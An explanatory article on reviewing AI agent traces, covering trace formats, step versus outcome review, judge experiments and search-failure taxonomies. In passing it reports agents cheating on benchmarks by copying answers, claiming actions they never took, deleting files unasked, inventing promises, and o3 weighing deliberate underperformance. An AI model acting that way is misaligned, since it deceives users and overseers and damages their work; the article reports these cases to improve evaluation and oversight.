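# Trace review: checking an AI agent's retrieval, tool calls and reasoning step by step

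## What an agent trace contains

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result until it stops. The software around the model usually keeps a time-ordered record of what went into the model, what it wrote, which outside programs it called and what those programs returned. This record is called a trace, or sometimes a trajectory, transcript or log. Trace review means reading the trace step by step to find errors that can't be seen in the final result or explained by it. A person, a program, a model or another agent can do the review.

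### How an agent works

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a database or pay anyone. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts that set out its job, the tools it may use, any search index behind those tools, the rules for what stays in the text the model reads, and the control loop that runs the agent.

A tool is an ordinary program, such as a search engine, a calculator or a payment system, with a description that the model can read. To use it, the model writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as search words or an order number. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the text for the next model call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so it can use information from earlier in the run only if the scaffold includes it in that text.

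Each step in a trace is a piece of reasoning or an action, together with the observation that follows. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe a similar loop. At each step the model may revise a plan, act or prepare an answer, and results and error messages feed into the next step. The loop ends when the agent decides that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Some runs take a few calls and others take thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents or parallel branches.

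Some papers call the scaffold a "harness", but Kirgis and colleagues reserve "evaluation harness" for separate infrastructure that hosts the agent during a test, tracks its model calls and handles the grading. They admit that the boundaries blur, since many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) come with their own scaffold.

### An invented example: order 4471

In this invented run, a shop's customer-service agent must refund order 4471, which a customer bought for €80 on 12 March and returned 28 days later, on 9 April. The agent has four tools: a search over the shop's policies, an order lookup, a calculator and a refund tool.

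| Step | What the agent does | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the refund policy | A superseded page from 2024, with a 30-day window |
| 2 | Looks up order 4471 | €80, bought 12 March, returned 9 April |
| 3 | Repeats the search | The same 2024 page |
| 4 | Writes that "the policy in force" allows 30 days | None |
| 5 | Calculates 80 × 1 | 80 |
| 6 | Refunds €80 | A confirmation from the refund tool |
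| 7 | Replies to the customer | None; the run ends |

The current policy also allows 30 days, but it requires a check that the goods are unopened, which the agent never makes. The goods happen to be unopened, so the refund is correct. The run still contains four kinds of fault that are not visible in the €80 refund: a wrong source, needless calls, an unsupported claim and a missing check.

### Inputs, execution and outputs

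Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and picture it as a sandwich with the agent's steps in the middle.

The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. They include the task and its constraints, the scaffold's settings (which tools exist, when to stop) and any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). For order 4471, the inputs would be the refund request, the descriptions of the four tools and any instructions from the shop about handling returns. In a test, the benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold supplies the tools, and the model's provider may add its own instructions, so working out exactly what the agent saw can take some effort.

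The execution is the loop, from the first search to the refund. Kirgis and colleagues single out the model's reasoning as the part to keep, because an intention often appears there before the agent acts on it.

The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, the grading. The shop would look at the reply and the €80 that left its account. A benchmark would pass the submission to a grader, which might match it against a stored answer, run software tests on it or have another language model judge it. Graders make mistakes too. A matching rule can be too strict, and a model judge can give different verdicts on the same work, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to also include the grader's input, its rubric (the written marking rules) and its decision.

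How much of this a reviewer needs depends on the question. The execution alone may be enough to learn what an agent can do. A reviewer who suspects that an agent gamed its test also needs the full instructions and constraints, since a shortcut can look just like a permitted method. In the refund example, if the shop had told its agent to inspect all returned goods, that instruction would be in the inputs, and a reviewer with only the seven steps couldn't know that the agent had ignored it.

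### How tracing systems store a run

Many tracing systems store a run as spans. A span is the record of one timed operation, with a name, a start, an end and a set of labelled fields. Spans can sit inside other spans, so a run forms a tree. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software leaves as it runs, has written conventions for generative AI. The walkthrough in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* has the typical shape: an `invoke_agent` span at the top, and below it a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool run. The refund would come out roughly like this:

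```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├─ chat                          requests a policy search
├─ execute_tool search_policy    step 1
├─ chat                          requests the order
├─ execute_tool look_up_order    step 2
├─ chat                          requests the search again
├─ execute_tool search_policy    step 3
├─ chat                          makes the claim (step 4), requests the sum
├─ execute_tool calculate        step 5
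├─ chat                          requests the refund
├─ execute_tool issue_refund     step 6
└─ chat                          writes the reply (step 7)
```

The trace records the seven steps as twelve spans. The claim about "the policy in force" is a sentence inside the model call that also requests the calculation, not a separate span, so a reviewer who reads only the tool spans will miss it.

The same run could also produce a different tree. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* that span structure depends on the instrumentation (the code that writes the trace) as well as the agent. One system might add a `retrieval` span for each policy search, while another logs the search as a plain tool call. Coding agents already differ in what they export. According to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot emits traces, OpenAI's Codex exports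 structured log events, and Claude Code exports metrics and log events, with trace support still in beta.

Traces also vary in length. At Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other companies, a trace covers one turn, which is one request to the agent and its response. A session is a conversation of one or more turns. If the customer had first asked about the return window and then demanded the money in a second message, the run would produce two traces, and a reviewer would need both.

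The content of each span matters more than the shape of the tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* make most of that content opt-in, so it is absent until a developer turns it on.

| Span | Typical fields without opting in | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent's name and version, conversation identifier | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
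| `chat` | Model, token counts, reason the model stopped | Instructions and messages |
| `execute_tool` | Tool's name and description, call identifier | Arguments and result |
| `retrieval` | Identifier of the data source | Query text, documents retrieved |

With the default settings, a trace of the refund would show that `search_policy` ran twice and how long each search took, but not the search words or the 2024 page. A reviewer could guess that the second search repeated the first but could not confirm it, and could not see that the source was wrong.

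Leaving content out by default is sensible because prompts and tool results often contain personal data and take up a lot of storage, and a company may not want everyone who watches its servers to read its customers' messages. OpenTelemetry lets developers record no content, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and keep only a reference in the trace. It recommends the last option for live systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern. A reviewer then needs access to the separate store as well as the trace. Defaults also vary between products. Of two frameworks that work with Cloudflare's tracing, Think omits messages and tool data by default, while Flue stores them.

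These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. The field names above come from the text before that move. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the model provider field in 1.37 and the addition of the `retrieval` span in 1.40. OpenTelemetry says that existing instrumentation built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old output by default, so two traces from the same week may use different names for the same thing. A program that checks traces from several systems has to handle these differences.

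The format can also hold a reviewer's findings. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the name of an evaluation measure, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and a written explanation. Madvil and colleagues note that the conventions record what happened during a run but don't assess whether it was correct, so someone else has to fill in these fields.

### What a trace may lack

A trace is not a full record even with every content field switched on. Cloudflare warns that its traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation" because size limits may cut off long messages, reasoning, tool arguments and results. Traces also expire after three days on Cloudflare's free plan and seven on the paid one, according to its price list, so a trace would be gone if a customer complained a month later. Other gaps would remain even with unlimited storage.

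**Reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, but the trace can hold only what the model's provider releases, which may be just a summary or nothing at all. Even without any reasoning text, the trace may still include the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, because OpenTelemetry has a separate field for it. A reviewer who saw a count of 2,000 reasoning tokens before the refund would know that the model had produced a good deal of text at that point, but not whether the text mentioned the condition of the goods.

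**Text dropped from the context.** A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, called its context window, so in a long run the scaffold deletes or condenses older material. The refund run is too short for this to matter, but in a run of a thousand steps, the order details from step 2 may have disappeared from the context by step 900 while remaining in the trace. A reviewer who reads the trace from the top then has information that the agent no longer had. To see what the agent had at each step, a reviewer can compare the exact messages that went into each model call. The conventions require the input field to list these messages in the order the model received them, but OpenTelemetry also allows instrumentation to filter or truncate that field. When a passage is missing, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the scaffold withheld it from the model or the instrumentation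 didn't record it.

**The state of outside systems.** A trace records what a tool returned, but not the state of the database, website or bank account behind it. The confirmation at step 6 is a message from the refund tool, so a reviewer would have to check the payment system to find out whether €80 reached the customer. The order lookup gives a date of return, but nothing in the seven steps shows whether the goods in the warehouse are unopened. A test harness can save the state of a simulated shop before and after the run, but a live system changes constantly, and the order or the policy page may have changed by the time someone reads the trace.

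**Documents the search never returned.** A `retrieval` span can list the documents a search returned, but it may omit their text, since the OpenTelemetry minimum is an identifier and a relevance score for each document. Documents that the search didn't return are not recorded. For example, the trace of order 4471 contains two copies of a page with a 30-day window, which the agent treats as current, but it doesn't contain the shop's current policy. If the page has no date, a reviewer can discover the newer policy only by looking outside the trace.

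## Errors that the final result does not show

Outcome review judges a run only by its final answer or end state. Step review judges each step in the trace, so it can find faults in a run whose result is perfect. Reviewers use "outcome" in different ways. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the final state of the environment. For a flight-booking agent, that is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent says in its last message. Other reviewers read only the last message. If an agent politely confirms a refund, they might miss that the amount was wrong, which a check of the shop's account would catch.

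### When the result and the path disagree

An agent can reach the right result by a faulty path, as with order 4471, where the refund was correct but the agent had skipped a required check. Such runs are common on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers under a written policy. For *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check the full transcripts against the policy and the expected answers. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. Some agents misstated the policy, and others claimed actions they had not taken. The count also includes milder faults, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, and GPT-5 was one of the three agents under test. Cao and colleagues analysed only 131 cases by hand, so the upper figure deserves some caution.

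An agent can also do nearly everything right and fail. It might read the current policy, inspect the goods and then type €8 instead of €80. Outcome review correctly fails that run, but it gives the same mark to an agent that never looked up the order. A grader can also reject sound work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Other tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes to these problems and a move to a less constrained scaffold, so grading explains only part of the gain.

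Finally, an agent can do harm without changing the result. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents on 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, eight times each. No task called for deleting a file, yet agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs (0.12%). The marking criteria cover only what the finished work must contain, so a deletion doesn't lower the score unless it damages that work. Such deletions are rare, but a law firm might mind losing one client file more than getting several bad memos.

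### The trajectory-judge experiment

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what a reviewer misses by reading only the result. The agent works at a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate the case, and then reply. The refund tool pays out even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, as a real payment system would.

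A fixed script first handles each case correctly. A program then plants one error by changing the script's list of calls at one step and running the new list, so every observation still comes from the tools. Each faulty run has a clean parent, the correct run it was made from. Nobody has to label the errors by hand, because the changed step is already known. The program planted six kinds of error, 50 times each.

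| Planted error | Is the refund or escalation still correct? | Does the final reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Yes | No |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | In half of the runs | No |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | No |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | No | Yes |
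| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Yes |

Five reviewers judged these 300 runs and 100 clean ones. The main comparison used the same small model, Qwen2.5 14B, in two roles. The outcome judge received only the customer's request and the final reply, while the step judge received every thought, tool call and observation and was instructed to check each step. The other reviewers were a program with eight fixed rules, a smaller Llama 3.1 8B model as a second step judge, and a majority vote over three passes by the 14B step judge.

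The outcome judge received exactly the same text for the first four kinds of error as for the clean parent, so it could not tell them apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those errors, depending on the kind.

### Why recall can mislead

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a reviewer flags. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 faulty runs and their 100 clean parents, and flags 60 of each:

- recall = 60/100 = 0.6
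- discrimination = 60/100 − 60/100 = 0

This reviewer flags 60 of the 100 faulty runs, a recall of 0.6, but also flags 60 of the 100 clean ones. A flagged run is therefore no more likely to be faulty than an unflagged one. Recall does not count the clean runs that were flagged, so a reviewer who flagged 60 faulty runs and only 10 clean ones would have the same recall but a discrimination of 0.5.

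Mohammadi calls this difference paired discrimination, because it compares each faulty run with its own parent. Pairing matters because a judge may flag some kinds of case far more often than others. The outcome judge flagged 33% of all clean runs, but it flagged 13 of the 17 clean full-price refunds and none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated an order that was expired, non-refundable or another customer's. One type of error, refunding without the eligibility check, can only happen where a refund is due. The judge flagged 74% of these errors, 41 points above its rate on all clean runs, but its paired discrimination on them was zero because it flagged their clean parents just as often.

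| Reviewer | Recall | False alarms on clean runs | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 0.67 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| Outcome judge, 14B | 0.61 | 0.33 | +0.16 |
| Step judge, 14B | 0.86 | 0.00 | +0.83 |
| Step judge, 8B | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Vote over three 14B step reviews | 0.84 | 0.01 | +0.81 |

The last column covers the 251 faulty runs whose parents were among the 100 clean runs and compares each with its own parent, so it can differ from recall minus the false-alarm rate. For the outcome judge, that subtraction would give 0.28, compared with the paired +0.16, because many of the errors were in refund cases, which the judge often flagged even when they were clean. The 8B model has the best recall in the table but is useless as a detector because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

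Splitting the errors by severity doesn't solve the problem. The outcome judge flagged 84% of the errors that spoiled the refund or escalation and 45% of those that didn't. After pairing, these figures fall to +0.39 and +0.05, and the remainder comes entirely from the two kinds of error that change the reply.

The 14B step judge distinguished every error of the other four kinds from its clean parent and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. That sample is small, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

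The judge did much worse on the reply itself. Of the four invented promises, it caught the voucher all 8 times but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. One reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which no observation mentioned. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A separate check of the reply against the evidence might help, but Mohammadi did not test one.

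The two 14B judges differed in both their instructions and what they could read, so in October Mohammadi tested all four combinations. On errors that left the reply unchanged, the model that could read every step had a discrimination of +0.69 when told to judge only the reply and +1.00 when told to check each step. Without the steps, its discrimination was no higher than zero with either instruction. The software running the model had also changed since the first runs in August, and the reply-only judge's recall on these errors fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although its input was the same and its discrimination was still zero.

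These scores come from one simulated desk and two small models, and real agents don't make the six kinds of error in equal numbers. Mohammadi also let the 14B model handle 60 cases itself. Automatic checks found fault with 13 of them, all because the agent had stopped too early, which a reply can reveal. The step judge flagged only 6 of the 13, while the reply-only judge flagged 11. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the checks, compared with 4 for the step judge. The same model was both agent and judge, and the checks could not detect two of the six kinds of error, but the result still suggests that step review does not always catch more than reply-only review.

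### What benchmark scores leave out

Kirgis and colleagues apply step review to benchmarks, where people often use a pass rate to represent everything a buyer wants to know. They describe three threats to the credibility of these scores and take most of their examples from other groups' published reports.

A score may misstate what an agent can do, which is a problem of internal validity. Scores can be too high because agents cheat. Some web agents found a benchmark's answers online and copied them, and some coding agents looked up a future version of the software in its change history. Scores can also be too low, as when a grading bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

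Even an accurate score may be a poor predictor of how useful an agent is outside the test, a problem of external validity. For example, SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, but project maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass, partly because the code is hard to read or ignores the project's standards.

A good score can also hide unsafe behaviour. When web agents had to follow a policy, nearly 40% of their successful runs broke it. In another test, OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on purpose in its written reasoning before giving an honest answer. These examples show that each problem occurs, but most of them do not show how often.

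Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They measured pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all five attempts, averaged over the tasks. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the traces and judged whether the failed runs deserved to pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

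They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the flawed half, so removing those tasks would nearly double the score whether they were unfair or just hard. Reviewers did not fully agree on which they were. A separate check by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks and matched the verdict of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50. GPT-5 and Sonnet found nearly all of the 25 tasks but also flagged many others, for totals of 35 and 33. The exact count is a matter of judgement, but two separate teams put it at about half.

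The traces also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had about the same pass^5. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, the customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often.

### The case for judging results

An agent that finds a better route to the right refund deserves credit. Anthropic found that checking for an exact order of tool calls was too rigid, because agents often find valid approaches that test designers did not expect. It advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns against requiring a rigid tool sequence for complex tasks. Mohammadi's results support this advice. A rule that required the script's exact order caught all 50 runs in which the agent skipped the policy, with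 no false alarms on the clean runs. But on the cases that the 14B model handled itself, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

Checking steps against a fixed order is only one way to review them. A reviewer can accept any route and still object to a refund issued without an eligibility check. Anthropic also tells developers to read transcripts, and doesn't take scores at face value until someone has. Kirgis and colleagues add that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave later. The agent that refunded order 4471 without the check may skip it again for the next customer, whose goods may have been opened. Results alone are enough when they capture everything the user cares about and the steps can do no harm, as with a calculation that has one correct answer.

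Another objection is that better benchmarks would make trace review unnecessary. A well-built test could check for an inspection record before passing a refund, or compare the files before and after a run. For faults that designers foresee, this takes less work than reading traces and is probably more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory but doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut. On τ-bench, people had to read the traces to find out which tasks needed repair.

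Models that review traces also take time and make errors. Mohammadi's step judge took 10.4 seconds per run, compared with 3.5 for the outcome judge. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting one kind of behaviour in a text is easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That seems right, but by their own count about a third of the tasks that GPT-5 flagged on τ-bench were sound, so people still had to check its findings.

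A reviewer who sees the trace may also be swayed by it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a model judge even when the actions and observations stay the same. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer traces as one bias of judges that compare two runs.

Vidgen and colleagues withhold the trace from their judge, but for a narrower reason. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also competes on the leaderboard, so it might favour its own runs. It receives the task, the finished work, a log of the changes the agent made and one marking criterion at a time. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 grades, and it wrongly passed only one of 84 criteria on its own work. These figures support using it to check finished work against precise criteria, but they provide little evidence about faults in the agent's steps. They also don't show how much hiding the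 trace helped, because the judge never saw one. A shop that needs to know whether its agent inspected the goods has to let the reviewer see the agent's calls and observations, although it could leave out the agent's commentary.

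## Wrong retrieval

In the run for order 4471, the agent searched for the refund policy, got a superseded page from 2024 and treated it as current. This step is an example of wrong retrieval, in which the agent fails to obtain the evidence the task needs or mistakes unsuitable material for it. Wrong retrieval can also happen when the search returns the right document, if the agent never opens it or copies a number from the wrong column. To find the fault, a reviewer follows each piece of evidence through the run and looks for the step where the agent lost it.

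### Following the evidence

Suppose an agent must work out how many books the library in Millbrook, an invented town, lent from 2021 to 2024. The library publishes each year's figure in a separate annual report, so the agent needs four documents. The correct total is 172,000. The agent takes the 2023 figure of 48,000, multiplies it by four and answers 192,000.

| Stage | What the reviewer checks | Library run |
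|---|---|---|
| Searched for | Did any query aim at this evidence? | Yes, for all four reports |
| Returned | Did the document come back? | 2021, 2022 and 2023 |
| Opened | Did the agent open the document itself? | 2022 and 2023 |
| Read correctly | Did the agent take the right fact from it? | Yes, from both |
| Verified | Did the agent check that the source was reliable, current and about the right thing? | No |
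| Used | Does the answer rest on it? | 2023 only |

Recall at a given stage is the share of the needed documents that get that far. (For a reviewer, recall was the share of faulty runs flagged. Here it counts documents.)

- returned: 3/4 = 0.75
- opened: 2/4 = 0.5
- used: 1/4 = 0.25

The run loses one report at each of these points. The search did not return the 2024 report, the agent saw the 2021 report in its results but did not open it, and it read the 2022 figure but did not use it. A developer could not tell from the final 0.25 alone which of these failures to fix.

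Recall doesn't always fall from one stage to the next. Search tools usually return a short extract from each document, called a snippet, and if the snippet contains the figure, the agent can use a report it never opened. An agent can also fail to open a page without making a mistake. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that websites' defences against automated visitors blocked an agent called MiroThinker in 392 of the 4,666 steps logged across 100 web-search tasks.

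### Retrieval gaps and utilisation gaps

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed runs into retrieval gaps, where the agent never retrieves the necessary evidence, and utilisation gaps, where it retrieves the evidence but still gives a wrong answer.

After a retrieval gap, the agent needs better queries or a new idea of what to look for. Reading more carefully won't help, because the evidence isn't in what it retrieved. After a utilisation gap, the agent needs to open the page, compare the possible answers or check its choice against the question. More searching may do harm, since snippets already filled 66% to 85% of the context in the runs that Liu and colleagues studied.

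They tested six agents with the same scaffold and search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, people had marked the relevant documents (6.1 on average) and identified which of these were "gold" documents, containing enough to derive the answer (2.9 on average). A program could check whether an agent had found the evidence by comparing the identifiers of the documents it retrieved with those of the marked documents. Only the final answers needed to be judged by a model, GPT-4o.

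| Agent | Correct answers | Gold documents returned | Median searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

Accuracy rose with recall, the share of relevant documents returned, and not with the number of searches. The correlation between accuracy and recall after 25 searches was 0.99, compared with 0.50 for the share of opened documents that were relevant and 0.16 for the amount of text in the context. Correlations across six agents can't prove much, but a comparison within questions supports the same conclusion. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2%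 for the others. Question difficulty can't explain that difference because the agents were compared on the same questions. Better models may still be better at both searching and reading. Liu and colleagues estimate that recall accounts for 56% to 60% of the stronger agents' advantage over gpt-oss-120b.

Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of errors for five of the agents, and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6. Most agents therefore need both repairs. The split also depends on three counting rules.

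Liu and colleagues count a run that never produced an answer as a failure. Among runs that gave an answer, the share of errors due to retrieval gaps falls to 24.4% for Kimi and 39.0% for Tongyi, so most unfinished runs had not found a gold document.

A failure counts as a utilisation gap even if the search returned only one of the gold documents. If the four library reports were the gold documents, the Millbrook run would count as one, although the agent could not have found the 2024 figure by reading more carefully. Liu and colleagues report these partial cases separately. They make up 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilisation gaps, while in 71.4% of Kimi's, the search had returned every gold document. Retrieval gaps are divided similarly. In 55% to 67% of them, depending on the agent, the search returned no relevant documents, and in the rest it returned related material but no gold document.

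A document counts as retrieved once it appears in the search results, even if the snippet (at most 512 tokens) leaves out the decisive passage. Some utilisation gaps may therefore involve a page the agent never opened.

Even perfect retrieval would leave some errors. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant documents and no search tool, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, against an average of 59.5% for the six agents. GPT-4o is not the model the agents use, so better search alone might not close that gap. Some answers may also have been marked wrong only because of their wording. Of Kimi's wrong answers, 19.9% were close to the expected text, and Liu and colleagues think that fixing the format would recover roughly that share. This is probably optimistic, because an answer with the wrong year can also be close to the expected text.

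They repeated the test with four of the agents on 200 questions on the open web. Nobody had marked the relevant documents there, so a model judged whether the facts each agent had gathered were sufficient. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68% to 88% of the errors.

### Six causes of failed searches

A developer who wants to know what to change needs more than two groups. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by eight models on five search benchmarks. Every run used the same two tools, one to search and one to open pages. Annotators assigned each failure one of six causes, based on what had happened to the decisive evidence.

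| Cause | Share of runs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | 27.2% | The agent had possible answers but compared, dropped or updated them badly |
| Search coverage gap | 22.8% | The agent never looked for the evidence or never inspected it |
| Constraint neglect | 19.1% | The agent could see that its answer broke a condition in the question and kept it |
| Unverified source reliance | 16.5% | The agent found a source and relied on it without checking |
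| Entity–relation misbinding | 11.3% | The agent attached a fact to the wrong person, time or role |
| Unsupported answer | 3.0% | Nothing in the trace supports the answer, and no other cause fits |

When a failure has several causes, the earliest and most direct one determines its label. In one run, the task was to find the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. The agent worked out that 1729 is such a sum but not a cube, then answered 1729 because it decided that quiz writers use "cube number" loosely. The right answer was that no such number exists, since by Fermat's Last Theorem no cube is the sum of two positive cubes. The label is constraint neglect, because the agent had already found that 1729 was not a cube.

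Liang and colleagues conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures, since 77.2% of the runs fall outside the coverage gap. Liu and colleagues count failures differently, so this does not necessarily contradict their results. Liang and colleagues' annotators dropped runs that they could not diagnose from the trace alone, including some in which the search tool had failed and the decisive evidence never appeared, which lowers the coverage gap's share. They also gave each run a single label. An agent that fixes on the wrong person early may never retrieve a page about the right one. Liang and colleagues can label that run candidate mismanagement, while Liu and colleagues would record a retrieval gap.

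Liang and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failed runs. In the other runs, the answer may have been worded differently or the agent may have had to calculate it, but in many of them the evidence may never have been retrieved. The split also depends on the mix of agents. Coverage gaps caused 29% to 33% of the failures of agents that made few tool calls, and 16% to 19% for those that made the most.

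Liang and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the annotators' job. The model received the question, the wrong answer and the full trace, but no web access and no correct answer. Their system, SearchAuditor, has the same model review the trace three times in parallel. One review is free-form, one works back from each condition in the question that the evidence doesn't support, and one works forward through the run. Another call compares the three reports with the original messages around each suspected error and decides based on the evidence rather than by majority vote. A final call writes instructions for repairing the run.

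With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor named the right cause in 54.8% of the runs, compared with 52.0% for a single GPT-5.5 review and 27.2% for always choosing the most common cause. SearchAuditor named both the right cause and an acceptable step in 38.1% of the runs. Only one annotator labelled each run, after a model had suggested where the error might be. We therefore can't measure how often people would agree on the cause, which makes it hard to know how much better a perfect reviewer could do.

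The diagnoses helped fix some failed runs, though most still failed. Liang and colleagues took 213 failed runs by Kimi K2.6 on a separate benchmark, restarted each from the suspected step and added SearchAuditor's specific repair instructions. This fixed 17.4% of them. Starting again from scratch fixed 9.4%, and restarting from the same step with only general advice to reconsider fixed 5.6%.

### Linking each query to its evidence

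A reviewer can see from the trace whether the agent opened a document, but it is harder to tell whether the agent used it. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a trace into a graph that shows where each query and each part of the answer came from. The graph has a node for the question, each query with its results, the final answer, and the model's prior knowledge (what it learned in training). Four kinds of link connect the nodes.

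| Link | Condition for drawing it | Library run |
|---|---|---|
| Question to query | The query uses a requirement from the question | The agent searches for "Millbrook library loans 2021–2024" |
| Query to later query or answer | The later text uses something the earlier query retrieved | The 2023 report calls loans "issues", so the agent searches for "Millbrook library issues 2024" |
| Failed query to later query | The agent visibly responds to a failed or insufficient search | That search finds nothing, and the agent rewords it |
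| Prior knowledge to query or answer | Neither the question nor the results explain the content | The agent assumes that every year matched 2023 and multiplies by four |

A program first extracts the queries and results and marks the words that come straight from the question. A model then takes one query at a time, along with the agent's reasoning and all earlier results, and looks for the source of the remaining words. If several earlier queries could explain those words, SearchAtlas keeps a small set that covers all the words and chooses the most recent source in a tie. It treats names, dates and numbers in the answer similarly.

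Sang and colleagues compared these graphs with 100 that people had drawn from the same traces. The links matched with an average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of 0.860. The average was lower, at 0.769, for links showing that retrieved evidence was used in a later query or the answer. So reviewers should check an important link against the trace before relying on it.

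The graph can show that an agent investigated a requirement and then answered without it. Sang and colleagues tested whether runs that covered more of a question's requirements were more often correct on BrowseComp, the set of web-research questions from which BrowseComp-Plus derives. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a correct run has a higher coverage score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.459 when they counted a requirement wherever it appeared in the run, and 0.764 when they counted only requirements on the main path of evidence to the answer.

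SearchAtlas can trace only what the log contains. If a provider withholds a model's reasoning, a query based on an earlier result may appear to come from the model's prior knowledge.

### Where searches go wrong

The first direction an agent takes matters a lot on hard research questions. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 problems from each of several benchmarks and labelled each failed run by the earliest stage from which it could not recover. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures came during exploration, before the agent had found a reliable direction. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, only about 6% came during exploration, and more of the failures came later, when the agent put its answer together.

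Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the several directions that BrowseComp questions often leave open. They ran the same agent five times on each question and measured how much the search queries overlapped, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical queries. By the third round, the overlap was 0.16 on BrowseComp and still above 0.54 on GAIA. An agent that picks the wrong direction then tends to keep collecting material about the wrong thing.

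In an example from Liu and colleagues, the clues pointed to Idaho and its state bird, the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, made the other clues fit, and answered "Himalayan monal". Kimi K2.6 checked the candidate states one by one and answered correctly, with almost the same number of searches. Across all the runs in the study, agents found most of their evidence in the early searches and rarely made up later for what they had missed.

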